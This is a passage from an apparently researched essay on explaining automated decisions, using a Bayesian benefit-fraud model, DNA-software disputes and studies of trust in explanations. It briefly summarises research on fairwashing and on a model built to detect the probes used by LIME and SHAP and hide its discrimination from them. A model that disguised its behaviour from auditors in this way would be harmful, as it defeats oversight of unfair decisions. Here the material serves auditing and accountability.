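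| Explanation | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 | US Regulation B, for a lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior | No | No | No |
| Threshold | No, but probably needed | No | No |
| Balance sheet | Probably, in plain words | Partly, as the system's role is missing | Yes, and more than the rule requires |
| Two counterfactuals | Possibly, but the employer record is missing | Partly, as the system's role is missing | Probably, as they name both reasons |

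### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet argued that its method was a trade secret. EU law defines a trade secret as information that is not generally known, has commercial value because it is secret, and has an owner who takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A credit agency's formula could easily meet this definition. A benefit office would struggle to show commercial value because it does not sell its estimates, but a company that supplied its software might be able to.

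Austrian law generally denied people access to their data when access would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU held that the right to an explanation is not absolute, but that the GDPR does not allow a country to decide in advance that trade secrets override it. A company that considers information protected must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to information about other people, such as the scores that CK's expert wanted.

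The court can also let a few people see a secret without making it public. The EU's rules for trade secret lawsuits allow judges to limit access to documents and hearings, as long as at least one person from each side and the lawyers have access. Judges can also publish the decision with the secrets removed.

This arrangement makes sense, but it is slow. More than five years passed between the Austrian decision in CK's favour and the CJEU's ruling, which then sent the case back to Vienna. CK's dispute was about a phone contract, but a claimant who needs the money for rent cannot wait that long, so she depends on what the office tells her without a lawsuit.

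Trade secrecy also gives a company little reason to withhold the facts of one case. Disclosing CK's own data, and whether each item counted for or against CK, reveals much less than disclosing the formula.

### What a fraudulent claimant could do with the letter

A public office is more likely to worry about gaming, in which people change the facts a system looks at to get a better decision. This can be harmful or useful. A fraudulent claimant who registers at an address where she does not live changes the system's finding while still committing fraud. A borrower who pays off a debt improves her score and also becomes more likely to repay the next loan, so the lender benefits from her knowing what to do. An honest claimant who corrects an outdated register changes only the evidence, which now correctly shows that she is honest.

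Disclosing a reason can mislead even honest people if the fact it cites predicts the outcome without causing it. The CFPB's commentary gives "age of automobile" as an example of a reason that a lender must disclose even if the applicant cannot see its relevance. An applicant who borrowed to buy a newer car in response might raise her score while becoming less able to repay.

The benefit example shows what faking could cost. Among 10,000 claims, the office's original model would hold 252 of the 500 fraudulent ones and 342 honest ones. By the office's figures, this would leave it 333,000 euros better off than paying every claim. Suppose the office's letters circulate, and half of the fraudulent claimants who would have had an address mismatch update the register first.

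| Situation | Fraudulent claims held | Honest claims held | Gain over paying everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the letters circulate | 252 | 342 | 333,000 euros |
| Afterwards, with the old tables | 126 | 342 | 81,000 euros |
| Afterwards, with new tables | 180 | 380 | 170,000 euros |

Updating the tables recovers about a third of the loss. The likelihood ratio of a mismatch falls from 6 to 3, and the office does best by holding only claims with a new bank account and no matching employer record, whatever the address. It would then pay the claimant in the example. But the office still loses about half of the original gain, so its concern is reasonable if people behave this way.

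The assumption that half of them would is invented, and real evidence on this point is limited. One good case comes from Colombia, where a poverty score decided who could receive welfare. The economists Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover found that scores began to bunch just on the eligible side of the cut-off at about the time local officials learned the formula. This is strong evidence that people will exploit an exact formula and a known cut-off. But the officials had some influence over the records, and a letter explaining one person's decision reveals much less than the formula.

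American lenders, however, have had to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s, and they still find credit scores useful. This suggests that naming the main factors doesn't make a score useless, but it doesn't show whether publishing the weights would, since the law lets lenders keep those secret.

Under the GDPR, an office cannot refuse to explain a decision simply by saying that people might use the explanation to game the system. National law can restrict the right to an explanation, but only where this is necessary and proportionate for a purpose listed in Article 23. Such a law must define the scope of the restriction, provide safeguards against abuse, and let people know about the restriction unless telling them would defeat its purpose.

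### What many letters reveal together

Someone who collects enough explanations may be able to reconstruct the model, or at least predict what it will do. The benefit office's model is so small that a few letters with exact percentages would reveal most of it. A model with hundreds of inputs, like Rotterdam's, would require far more letters. Explanations generally make reconstruction easier, because each one contains more information than "pay" or "hold" alone.

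A copy of the system could hurt a company that sells its scores, and a fraudulent claimant could use one to test a claim before submitting it. A chat assistant that recalculates the estimate for any imagined set of facts makes copying a greater risk than a letter does, because people can ask it as many questions as they like. The office could reduce the risk by rounding the percentages, limiting the number of questions and answering only questions about the claimant's own file.

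Explanations can also reveal information about other people, mainly when they draw on very few cases. The statement that 72 of 224 similar claims are fraudulent identifies nobody, because it comes from tables that summarise thousands of claims. But if the office told the claimant that one of the two people in her town who moved in with a relative in March had committed fraud, she might be able to guess who it was. Showing her the most similar past case would be riskier still. A minimum group size would prevent most of this, but it would also rule out the narrower comparisons that would be most relevant to her.

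Neither risk seems large enough to justify leaving the reasons out of a letter about one claim. There is more reason for caution about disclosing exact formulas, allowing unlimited queries or releasing records of individual people.

### Alternatives to secrecy

The office can limit what it reveals by telling each claimant only about her own case. She needs to know which facts it used, whether each counted for or against her, and what further evidence she can send, but not how the office would treat a different combination of facts. This is roughly what the GDPR requires after a decision. Advisers and online forums can still compare letters, but they would have to work out for themselves how the office treats other combinations.

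The threshold is safer to publish than the weights, because a fraudulent claimant who knows only that the office holds claims above 20 percent does not know how to get a claim below that level. The public also has a good case for being told the judgement about losses behind the threshold.

A court or an auditor can see everything else, including the tables, the losses and the results of past investigations. Under the GDPR, data protection authorities can already demand any information they need, and their staff have a duty of secrecy. An auditor can also find problems that no single letter would reveal, such as a table that is wrong for people who live with relatives. But the auditor does not know that this claimant moved in March, so disclosing everything to an expert cannot replace explaining the decision to her. She may also reasonably distrust a decision based on evidence that only other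 people have seen.

The office can also rely on evidence that is hard to fake, so that disclosure does less damage. A claimant can change her address in the register herself, but faking an employer's record would usually take an accomplice. Such evidence can still be weak; the matching employer record, for example, only halves the odds of fraud.

Evidence that is hard to fake may also be hard for honest people to provide. Requiring a notarised tenancy agreement would deter some fraud, but it would also exclude a claimant who sleeps in her sister's spare room. The office should look for evidence that is much harder for fraudulent claimants to provide than for honest ones. Records it can collect directly from employers are better in this respect than documents claimants must obtain themselves, as long as claimants can see and correct those records.

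## How an explanation shows where the model is weak

An office that tells a claimant its real reasons also lets her find fault with them. A faithful explanation includes the guesses and shortcuts the system used, as well as the evidence. The office's letter can therefore show the claimant or her adviser that the decision was unsound, even if the office wants the decision to look sound.

When the office states its prior of 5 percent, people can ask where it got that figure. With a prior of 2.2 percent, the DWP's figure for benefit fraud in Britain, the probability of fraud in this claim would be 17 percent and the office would pay. The office would not have to defend this difference if it left its prior out of the explanation.

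Listing a separate weight for each finding shows that the office treats the findings as independent. A reader who sees the address and the bank account weighed separately can ask whether they overlap, a question that a score of 32 percent alone would be unlikely to prompt. In this case, an overlap would lower the probability to 19.1 percent.

A description of the paths shows which causes the model leaves out. In the original network, the only arrow into "address" comes from "fraud". Someone who has just moved house, or whose entry in the register contains a typing error, will immediately notice the missing cause and can point it out without knowing any probability theory.

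The threshold is different because it contains a value judgement, which a claimant can reject without having found a mistake.

Model builders can use explanations in the same way. Lacave and Díez advise them to check the reasoning even in cases the system gets right, because faulty reasoning can produce a correct answer by accident. They report that developers used the explanations in Elvira, the Spanish program, to debug a medical network called HEPAR-II.

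### Thirteen anaesthesia trainees

The most direct test of whether explanations make users more critical of a Bayesian network is a small study from the early 1990s. Suermondt and Cooper tested INSITE, the program that ranks findings and traces chains of reasoning, on ALARM, a 37-variable network for interpreting monitor readings during surgery.

Six anaesthesia residents and seven fourth-year medical students each judged ten short cases. They wrote down the possible diagnoses and what they would do next, then consulted the computer and answered again. For five cases they saw only ALARM's probabilities, and for the other five they could also ask INSITE for explanations. That gave 65 judgements under each condition.

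| Change or rating after using the computer | Without explanations | With explanations | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added a new wrong diagnosis | 7 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Wrong diagnoses became a larger share of the list | 6 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Planned more confident action, in an anaesthesiologist's opinion | 19 | 31 | Below 0.05 |
| Chose a more decisive type of action on the questionnaire | 20 | 24 | Not significant |
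| Rated the model as too simple | 14 | 24 | 0.10 |
| Rated the presentation as better than "clear" | 0 | 8 | 0.01 |

When the trainees had explanations, they made fewer new mistakes and became more confident, but they more often thought that the model was too simple. These results are compatible because an explanation can show both that a conclusion is sound for a particular patient and how much the model leaves out. Suermondt and Cooper thought this was probably what had happened. The explanations did not lead the trainees to rate the advice as more helpful.

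The evidence that explanations made the trainees more critical is weak. A p-value of 0.10 means that a difference at least this large would turn up about one time in ten even if explanations had no effect. Suermondt and Cooper call the result significant, but most researchers require 0.05. The number of judgements that rated the model above the middle of the scale also rose, from 9 to 11, so the explanations may have made opinions more varied rather than more critical.

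The statistical tests also treated the 130 judgements as if each came from a different person. A single trainee who disliked the model in all five explained cases would account for five of the 24 ratings of "too simple". That makes all the p-values unreliable, including the ones for wrong diagnoses.

The most important limitation is that ALARM's most probable diagnosis was correct in every case. Suermondt and Cooper chose the cases this way to avoid misleading the trainees, but as a result trainees could do well just by agreeing with the computer. The trial therefore cannot show whether the trainees who thought the model too simple would have caught it making a mistake. Explanations might equally have made them confident in a wrong answer, a question Suermondt and Cooper left for later research.

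### What an auditor can check

An auditor with access to the system does not have to wait for a user to notice something. One useful check is sensitivity analysis, which asks how wrong each number would have to be before the decision changed. In a Bayesian network this is fairly easy, because the posterior is always one linear function of a table entry divided by another. If x is the share of honest claimants with an address mismatch, then for this claim

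probability of fraud = 0.0072 / (0.0072 + 0.152x)

The probability falls to the 20 percent threshold when x is 0.19. The table gives the same calculation for each number the office used, with the others held fixed.

| Number | Office's figure | Figure at which the decision changes |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of fraud | 5% | 2.7% |
| Address mismatch in fraudulent claims | 60% | 32% |
| Address mismatch in honest claims | 10% | 19% |
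| New bank account in fraudulent claims | 60% | 32% |
| New bank account in honest claims | 20% | 38% |
| Matching employer record in fraudulent claims | 40% | 21% |
| Matching employer record in honest claims | 80% | None |
| Loss from paying a fraudulent claim | 2,000 euros | 1,056 euros |
| Loss from holding an honest claim | 500 euros | 947 euros |

Most of these figures would have to be wrong by a factor of about 1.9 to change the decision, so its reliability depends on how well the office knows each one. If the office had checked 100 honest claims, the true share with an address mismatch could plausibly be as high as 17 percent, which would still not change the decision. The prior is more worrying, because the office would pay if it used the British figure of 2.2 percent.

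Changing one number at a time can make a decision look more secure than it is. If 15 percent of honest claimants had an address mismatch and 26 percent had a new bank account, the office would pay, although neither change would be enough alone. Sensitivity analysis also tests only the numbers already in the model, so it can't show that the model is missing a box for moving house.

A conflict measure can sometimes reveal that something is missing. It compares how probable the findings are separately with how probable they are together:

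conflict = log [P(finding 1) × P(finding 2) × … / P(all the findings)]

A positive result means that these findings are unlikely to occur together according to the model. The cause might be a typing error, a rare case or a gap in the model. For the benefit claim, the result is −0.06 (using logarithms to base 2), so the measure gives no warning. An address mismatch and a new account are typical of a fraudulent claimant in the model, so the measure does not flag a claimant who has both because she moved.

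The auditor can find this fault by checking a large number of claims and counting those with both an address mismatch and a new account. The office's model predicts 370 in every 10,000. If the two overlap among honest claimants as much as they do in the network that includes moving house, the real number is 560. The auditor can compare the count with the prediction without knowing which claims were fraudulent, so this check is much cheaper than investigating the claims.

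The auditor does need investigations to check calibration, and should check it separately for different groups. Suppose the office corrects the overlap but still does not record who has moved. It would give all 376 claims in every 10,000 that share these three findings a 19.1 percent probability of fraud, which would be right on average. But 288 of the claimants would have recently moved, and only 5 percent of those would be committing fraud, compared with 65 percent of the other 88. The system may have no data on who belongs to the groups that matter, so the auditor has to think of those groups independently.

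An auditor should also be able to enter an old case into the version of the system that decided it and get the same result. She should then test the letter against the computation. If the letter says that the estimate would have been 7 percent without the address mismatch, removing the mismatch should produce 7 percent. She should also alter facts that the letter does not mention, such as the claimant's neighbourhood, and if the estimate changes, the letter was incomplete.

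### A DNA program that dropped evidence

Forensic DNA software has had more of this scrutiny than most systems, because defendants have a strong reason to look for faults. When several people have touched a gun, a swab from it contains a mixture of their DNA, and it may be unclear which genetic variants belong to whom. A program calculates how many times more probable the DNA results are if the suspect contributed to the mixture than if an unrelated person did. This likelihood ratio is often far larger than the office's 6 for an address mismatch.

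Modelling choices can change the result greatly. *People v Wakefield* (DiFiore, 2022) describes a murder case in which a New York police laboratory put the chance that an unrelated person had contributed to the DNA on a shirt collar at 1 in 1,088. The laboratory ignored weak signals, so it could use only 4 of the 15 locations it tested. TrueAllele, a commercial program, used all the signals in the same data and produced a likelihood ratio of 170 quintillion.

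New York City's medical examiner developed its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), in 2010. *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, 2019) reports that the city used it in about 1,350 criminal investigations between 2011 and 2017. For more than five years, the medical examiner refused to let defence experts examine the code, even if they promised to keep it secret. A federal judge ordered access in 2016.

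The experts found a function that the medical examiner had never disclosed. For each location on the DNA, it added up the frequencies of the observed variants in each of four population groups. If the total reached 97 percent in any group, the program ignored that location, whether it helped the prosecution or the defence. Totals above 100 percent should be impossible, but some occurred, and the function excluded the affected locations without fixing the cause. The medical examiner had added the function in 2011, soon after the program came into use, without telling the state commission that had approved the program. An official later said that there had been no need to tell the commission because the change did not affect the program's methodology.

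According to The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021), the examination revealed a flaw that tended to make FST overestimate the likelihood of guilt. Matthews and colleagues, two of whom are Legal Aid Society staff, measured the function's effect by running FST with and without it on the city's test samples. The function discarded data from 104 of 439 mixtures. When they compared 40 of the affected mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed to them, the function changed the verbal label for the strength of the evidence, such as "moderate" or "strong", in only 0.4 percent of comparisons.

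In their table, the label moved towards innocence 73 times and towards guilt 43 times among people who had not contributed, so the table does not show that the function mainly harmed innocent people. In four comparisons the program went from correctly excluding someone to wrongly including them, and in five it did the opposite. The effect was much larger for borderline results, with the label changing in 39 percent of comparisons where either version gave a likelihood ratio between 1/1,000 and 1,000. A defendant with a borderline result could not know whether the function had affected it, because the published description of FST did not mention the function.

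### Fifteen faults in STRmix

New York replaced FST with a program called STRmix, whose developers publish their errors. STRmix's *Summary of miscodes* lists fifteen coding faults that affected likelihood ratios and says that most had small effects. A laboratory found the first by repeating the calculations by hand. The second came to light in 2014, when Queensland's health authority raised a case with forensic scientists in South Australia. In STRmix (2016), the developers estimate that this fault changed likelihood ratios by about a factor of ten in either direction, and say they know of nobody whom it falsely included. The Markup reports that bugs in STRmix affected 60 Australian cases.

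Another fault shows why an auditor should not rely on reproducibility alone. STRmix uses random numbers, so two runs on the same sample normally give slightly different answers, and an analyst can judge the result's precision from how much they differ. Older versions chose the starting point for the random numbers by multiplying the day, hour, minute and second. Between midnight and 1 a.m. the hour is zero, so the product was zero and every run started from the same point. Repeated runs in that hour could therefore make a result look more precise than it was.

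A third fault occurred when a count exceeded about 2.15 billion, the largest number the program could store. The fault could make a true contributor appear absent from the mixture. The developers corrected it in one series of versions, then accidentally reintroduced it while making the code more efficient.

The developers themselves made most of these estimates of harm, so the estimates need independent confirmation. But fifteen published faults do not show that STRmix is worse than a program whose developers publish none, because STRmix's developers and users may only have looked harder or been more open about what they found.

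### Disputes over source code

Courts disagree about whether defendants may see the code. In New Jersey, Corey Pickett was charged with murder partly because of TrueAllele's results, and his lawyers asked to have an expert examine the program. Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic (2021) explains that the expert would have had to keep the code secret. The trial court refused the request, but Associated Press (2021) reports that an appeals court granted access.

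New York's highest court has been less generous. In *People v Williams*, Fahey (2020) held that a trial court should not have admitted FST's results without a hearing on whether scientists generally accepted the program. Fahey objected that "the sole developer and the sole user are the same" and called this an invitation to bias. The court still upheld the conviction because witnesses and video footage also identified the defendant. Two years later, in *People v Wakefield*, the court found nothing wrong with withholding TrueAllele's code from the defence. The defendant had argued that the code was in effect a witness against him, but the trial court thought it enough that he could question the program's developer.

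A federal appeals court agreed in March 2026 in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson* (Bove, 2026). TrueAllele had linked the defendant's DNA to a gun with a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion. The defence did not get the code, but it had the algorithm, a log of code changes and the chance to run the program on about 27,000 other DNA profiles. Five unrelated programs had also given similar ratios. The court held that this was enough to make the method testable, and that any remaining doubts were for cross-examination at trial.

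This reasoning is partly convincing. Running a program on samples of known composition shows how often it goes wrong, which reading the code does not. But experts found FST's undisclosed function by reading the code, and researchers then measured its effect by running the program, so an auditor needs to do both. Agreement between programs is good evidence that no single one is faulty, but they could still all share a wrong assumption.

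The court also accepted an estimated error rate of about one in 146 trillion for a result this strong. Nobody can have observed a rate that low, since it would take trillions of tests. The estimate must come from a calculation that assumes the model is right, so it cannot be evidence that it is. The court's more useful figure came from a 2014 study, which found false positives in 0.005 percent of comparisons.

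Courts have also split over whether to admit the evidence itself. In Lemieux (2025), a court in New Jersey refused to exclude results from STRmix. The same year, a federal court in New York excluded DNA evidence in a case where six biological relatives had used the same comforter. NACDL's *United States v. Tyler Scott Johnston* says that the court found gaps in the laboratory's capabilities and that the government had not given it necessary facts. The government appealed. Matthews and colleagues note that most of these programs assume the contributors to a mixture are unrelated. A lawyer who knows this can ask whether relatives shared the comforter.

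People do not always need a court order to see a program's code. The PR Newswire press release *DC Court Rules STRmix Source Code Inspection Is Available, But Unnecessary* (2019) says that the owners of STRmix let defence experts inspect its code on request. If so, a company can sell such a program and still let some outsiders inspect its code.

### What the official reviews concluded

In 2016, a council of scientific advisers to the US president called DNA-matching software promising but insufficiently validated, according to Prison Legal News' *Defense Attorneys Seek Access to DNA Matching Software's Source Code*. *DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), the fullest later review, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, concludes that such programs are the best available tool for interpreting mixtures. But a program's fitness for a particular case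 depends on tests with known samples of similar complexity, and the public data are not detailed enough for outsiders to assess reliability.

Several laboratories invited NIST to inspect their test data privately. NIST declined because people would then have to trust it instead of the laboratories. The same objection applies to a benefit office that shows its records to a single auditor and publishes nothing.

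Butler and colleagues also stress that a DNA sample has no single true likelihood ratio, because the result depends on the analyst's assumptions and the program's model. They summarise a 2024 comparison of two programs, TrueAllele and STRmix, by Greenspoon and colleagues. Out of 152 pairs of results, 52 percent differed by a factor of 100 or less, while 26 percent differed by at least 10,000. For one mixture of four people's DNA, one program's result strongly supported including a person and the other's strongly supported excluding them. Most of the large differences would not have changed the conclusion, but the differences in about 9 percent of the pairs might have. The results differed most when someone had left very little DNA.

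A report that gives only "11.5 trillion" shows none of this. The Federal Judicial Center, which trains American federal judges, advises scrutinising the software itself and cites the faults in FST as an example. A report should also include the model that produced the ratio, the analyst's assumption about the number of contributors, and how much the result changes under other reasonable assumptions.

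### Explanations that flatter the model

An organisation that knows explanations can expose its mistakes has a reason to choose explanations that do not. For example, the benefit office could tell the claimant only that it would have paid her if her address had matched. This is true, but it suggests that the problem lies with her and leaves out the prior, the threshold and the overlap.

The office also gains little from finding the overlap itself. Taking the overlap into account, an estimated 304 honest claimants and 72 fraudulent ones in every 10,000 claims share this claimant's three findings. Paying them all would avoid 152,000 euros of harm from wrongful holds and lose 144,000 euros to fraud, a net gain of just 8,000 euros by the office's own figures, though the correction would matter a great deal to the 304 honest claimants.

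A false explanation can also fit the decisions well. In *Fairwashing* (2019), Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues took models that treated groups unfairly and searched for short lists of rules that would imitate the models' decisions while looking fair. The lists they found agreed closely with the models but were considerably less unfair. An organisation could publish such a list as an explanation and point to how often it matched the real decisions. For example, a benefit office whose system penalised people for living with relatives could cite an address mismatch instead, since many of those people would have one.

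In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built a model whose explanations hid its discrimination. LIME and SHAP test a model by giving it many altered versions of a case, which often don't resemble real data. The model discriminated on real cases but not on those it detected as altered, so the explanations attributed its decisions to harmless facts.

Both experiments show what is possible, but they don't measure how often organisations do it. Matthews and colleagues found no evidence that New York had deliberately tried to disadvantage defendants, only "sloppy fixes" that nobody had a reason to reveal. A Bayesian network that prints its own tables is harder to disguise than a model that needs a separate explanation method, but an office could still publish one network and run another. To rule this out, an auditor has to compare the explanation with the running system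 on cases she chooses herself.

Developers also tend to design the tests of their own products. Of the 42 validation studies of TrueAllele that the government cited in the Anderson case, eight had been peer reviewed, and the program's developer had co-written seven of those. Matthews and colleagues suggest using public purchasing to change the incentives. Laboratories could favour products whose makers share their code, test results and lists of known bugs, and makers could pay outsiders to find faults. They also criticise contracts that forbid customers to publish their own tests.

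### Exposure helps when someone can act on it

A model has the same faults whether or not anyone can see them, and hiding them mostly means that the people they harm find out last. An organisation might still object that showing the weaknesses of a good model only encourages people to reject it. That worry would be reasonable if the weaknesses were harmless or nobody could do anything about them.

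The benefit of exposing a fault depends on who finds it and what they can change. The developers of HEPAR-II could correct their network directly. The trainees who thought ALARM too simple could at least look for diagnoses it did not include. Cadman Williams, the defendant in *People v Williams*, won his argument about FST but stayed convicted, which may well have been right given the other evidence. The ruling still made it harder for prosecutors to use such a program without a hearing.

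A claimant is in a weaker position than any of them. She may be the first to notice that moving house explains both findings, but the caseworker who reads her objection probably cannot change the model. If the caseworker only releases her payment, the office will go on holding other people's claims for the same reason. The office therefore needs someone who collects such objections and has the authority to change the model and reopen claims already held.

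## Whether explanations raise or lower trust

Giving claimants reasons for a decision may not make them trust the benefit office more. In the INSITE trial, trainees who saw explanations were more likely to think the model too simple. Unlike a trainee, a claimant usually cannot choose whether the office uses the system on her. She can only judge the decision, and then appeal, send what the office asks for, or avoid claiming again.

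Researchers ask about this opinion in different ways. A claimant may trust the calculation to be accurate and still think it unfair to hold anybody's money because of a calculation. She may think one decision fair but not accept that software should make such decisions. These attitudes don't determine what she will do, because she may distrust the office and still comply because she needs the money. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites a review of 83 papers on trust in AI-assisted decisions, which found that definitions of trust were often incomplete or missing.

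### Eighty-eight people and a car accident

The main study of how the public reacts to an explained Bayesian network is by Babakov and colleagues. They recruited 124 people online, all of whom had completed at least technical or community college. Participants took about half an hour, starting with a lesson on Bayesian networks and a five-question quiz. The researchers excluded three people for meaningless or AI-written answers, eight for finishing in under 15 minutes and 25 for getting more than one quiz question wrong, which left 88.

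Each participant considered one of two accidents in a network about car insurance. In the first, the car had anti-lock brakes but no airbags, the driver's medical costs were about $10,000, and the network estimated the damage to the car. In the second, the medical costs were high but the car was sturdy and cheap to repair, and the network estimated how severe the accident was. Participants saw the prediction first alone, then with a diagram and text based on factor arguments.

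Before the explanation, participants rated whether the prediction was clear and justified and whether they needed an explanation. Afterwards, most agreed that the explanation was clear, helped them understand and increased their trust.

Participants in Babakov and colleagues' study said that their trust had risen after they saw the explanations. They did this by agreeing with a positively worded statement, shortly after a lesson that included why such networks need explaining. The paper concludes that the explanations significantly improved trust, but the study could not measure that because it did not ask about trust before the explanation and had no control group.

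The written comments are more useful. After seeing the prediction alone, many participants wanted to know how much each fact had counted, especially when the facts pointed in different directions. After the explanation, some asked where the starting probabilities came from. One reason for doubt was that the network initially gave "no damage" the highest probability, although some damage seemed almost inevitable in an accident. A balance sheet would show how much each fact counted. To show where the starting probabilities came from, the benefit office would need to explain in its letter how it arrived at its 5 percent prior, which the template does not include.

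Babakov and colleagues knew of only two earlier studies that had tested explanations of Bayesian networks on people, with 16 and 25 participants. They overlooked the INSITE trial, in which participants were asked whether the advice was helpful. Nyberg and colleagues did include a control group, but they measured correct answers and usability, not trust. So most of the better experiments on trust concern other kinds of system, or use invented letters that no system produced.

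### Disappointed students

*How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) tested explanations on people receiving a real decision about themselves. They were 103 students on an online course who had marked one another's essays. Software adjusted the marks to allow for harsh, lenient and unreliable graders. Each student then received a final grade with one of three messages, chosen at random. The shortest gave the grade and said only that it came from their peers. The second described the adjustment, and the third also showed the individual marks and how the software had changed them.

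The students then rated how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged these ratings into a trust score from 0 to 6. He counted students as disappointed if their essay received a grade more than two points below the one they had given it themselves.

| Message | Trust among disappointed students | Trust among the others |
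|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Description of the adjustment | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Description and individual marks | 2.77 | 3.89 |

With the shortest message, disappointed students trusted the grading much less than the others did. With the description, the two groups trusted it about equally, but when the marks were added, disappointed students again trusted it less. The effect of disappointment differed significantly between the messages (p = 0.035), but only 30 to 39 students received each one, so the averages are rough. Averaged over all students, the choice of message made no significant difference, so researchers who ignored the students' expectations could easily have concluded that explanations don't affect trust.

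Kizilcec suggests two reasons why the extra information lowered trust. It may have confused the students, who rated their understanding lower with the third message than with the second. Or it may have drawn their attention away from the procedure and back to the grade they disliked. He had seen something similar in a university class, where students were relieved to hear that the instructor would correct for harsh graders, then became upset again when they saw the original and corrected grades.

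The second message comes closer than anything else in these experiments to explaining Bayesian reasoning, because it mentioned "a prior for class grades". Few students are likely to have learned much from that phrase. But the message also told them that the procedure corrected for bias, and Kizilcec thinks this statement may have been necessary for the message to work.

The office should still give the facts of the case as well as describe its procedure, because a claimant needs to see the address mismatch in order to correct it. A student in the experiment could do little with the individual marks except compare them with the grade she wanted. The experiment is a better reason for leaving out the decibans than for leaving out the facts.

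### Refusals with and without reasons

In a much larger experiment, *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024), 4,250 people in Germany read three letters in which a public authority refused to move an asylum seeker closer to his sister, to give a child a daycare place or to admit a student to a master's course. Each participant randomly received one of five kinds of reasoning and was told that either a person or a machine had made the decisions. They rated the fairness of the decision and of the procedure on a seven-point scale. The table shows how much each kind of reasoning raised the average rating, compared with a letter that gave no reasons.

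| Reasons in the letter | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| "Applicable regulations" | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| The general rule | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| The rule and what would have changed the outcome | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| The rule and the cause in this case | +0.82 | +1.22 |

People rated human decisions as fairer than automated ones, but giving individual reasons reduced the difference from over half a point to about 0.2. The reasons also mattered more than who decided. The researchers estimated that an automated refusal with a case-specific reason scored about 0.6 points higher than a human refusal without reasons.

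Causes and counterfactuals did about equally well overall, except in the daycare letter, where the cause raised the rating by 1.46 points and the counterfactual by 1.06. The cause was that the centres the mother had chosen were full. The counterfactual was that she might have got a place if she had considered centres further away, which may have sounded like blame. "If your address had matched the register" could also sound like blame to a claimant who has done nothing wrong.

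The first row of the table shows a problem with judging explanations by fairness ratings. A letter that mentioned only "applicable regulations" gave the applicant no information, yet when the decision was automated, it raised fairness ratings about a quarter as much as a real reason did. When a person had decided on the university application, it raised them about as much as individual reasons did.

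The experiment had a control group and a large, representative sample, but participants judged letters to invented people, and none of the reasons involved a probability. "The daycare centres are full" is a complete reason for a refusal, unlike "there is a 32 percent chance that you are committing fraud".

Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, tested explanations in two scenarios, one about suspected welfare fraud and the other about a refused visa. Explaining the decision did more for the algorithm's perceived trustworthiness than making the algorithm accessible, and it partly raised trust in the human decision-maker as well, but the effects differed between the scenarios. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025) repeated the study in *A Replication of "Explaining Why the Computer Says No"*. FORRT's atlas of replications classes the outcome as mixed, because explanations again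 raised trust but accessibility mattered too.

*Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2024) tested a mock version of a Dutch police advice system on representative samples of 717 and 1,005 people. Every kind of explanation in the study raised trust and made people more likely to follow the advice. The paper suggests that people may trust such a system more when they see the government trying to explain it, whatever the explanation contains. That would also help explain the success of "applicable regulations".

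### People who claim benefits

Most participants in these experiments did not necessarily depend on the decisions they were judging. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) compared claimants with non-claimants in three studies with 3,249 people in Britain and the United States. The studies did not test explanations, but their results show that it is risky to treat the general public's views as those of claimants.

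In the British study, 1,462 people, about half of them receiving Universal Credit, considered software that would decide claims up to three weeks faster than public servants but wrongly reject up to 20 percent more. They rated their preference between the two on a scale from 0 to 100. Claimants were 5.7 points less willing than the other participants to let the software decide, and the difference in a representative American sample was 5.9 points. Even when the software was as fast and accurate as public servants, the British participants slightly preferred the public servants.

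In Britain, people who did not claim benefits also overestimated claimants' willingness to accept the software by 4.2 points, although the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Claimants' guesses about non-claimants were roughly accurate. Non-claimants who had claimed another benefit in the past, or who knew a current claimant, did not guess detectably better.

Some participants in the British study were also told that claimants could ask for redress if the software wrongly rejected them. These participants believed this, but it did not significantly change their preferences. A line about appeals at the bottom of the benefit letter may therefore do little to make claimants accept the system, though they still need to know that they can appeal.

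Differences of about 6 points in 100 are modest, so results from the general public still have some use. But an office that tested its letter only on the public would probably overestimate how well claimants would respond to it. Whether a good explanation would narrow the difference is unknown.

### Ninety studies and a small average

People tend to trust many kinds of AI system slightly more when they are more explainable. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2. They call this moderate, but it accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation in trust. The results also varied greatly between studies, so the average is a poor guide to what would happen in any particular benefit office.

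In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people rated charts that explained an AI system's predictions, with and without a language model's written explanation of the chart. Average trust was 3.76 out of 5 without the written explanation and 4.01 with it, a difference of roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. Perceived understanding rose slightly more, from 3.61 to 3.96. No decision about the participants depended on the predictions.

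*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) examined what people did with predictions as well as what they understood. It compared a group that got no explanation with groups that got importance scores, counterfactuals with a single value or counterfactuals with a range of values. Only the ranges significantly improved understanding and the trust people showed in their behaviour. This does not establish that ranges work better than single values, because two methods with similar effects can fall on opposite sides of the threshold for significance. The result does suggest that an office should not expect every list of influential facts to change how people act.

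### "Reducing a human being to a percentage"

Some people object to a statistical judgement itself, and a better account of the statistics does not answer them. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, carried out three studies with invented cases in which a computer decided against someone. The cases included a refused loan, a missed promotion and a bank account frozen on suspicion of money laundering. The researchers tested four styles of explanation:

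- how strongly each fact counted for or against the person
- how much each fact would have had to differ to change the outcome
- the most similar case from the system's past data
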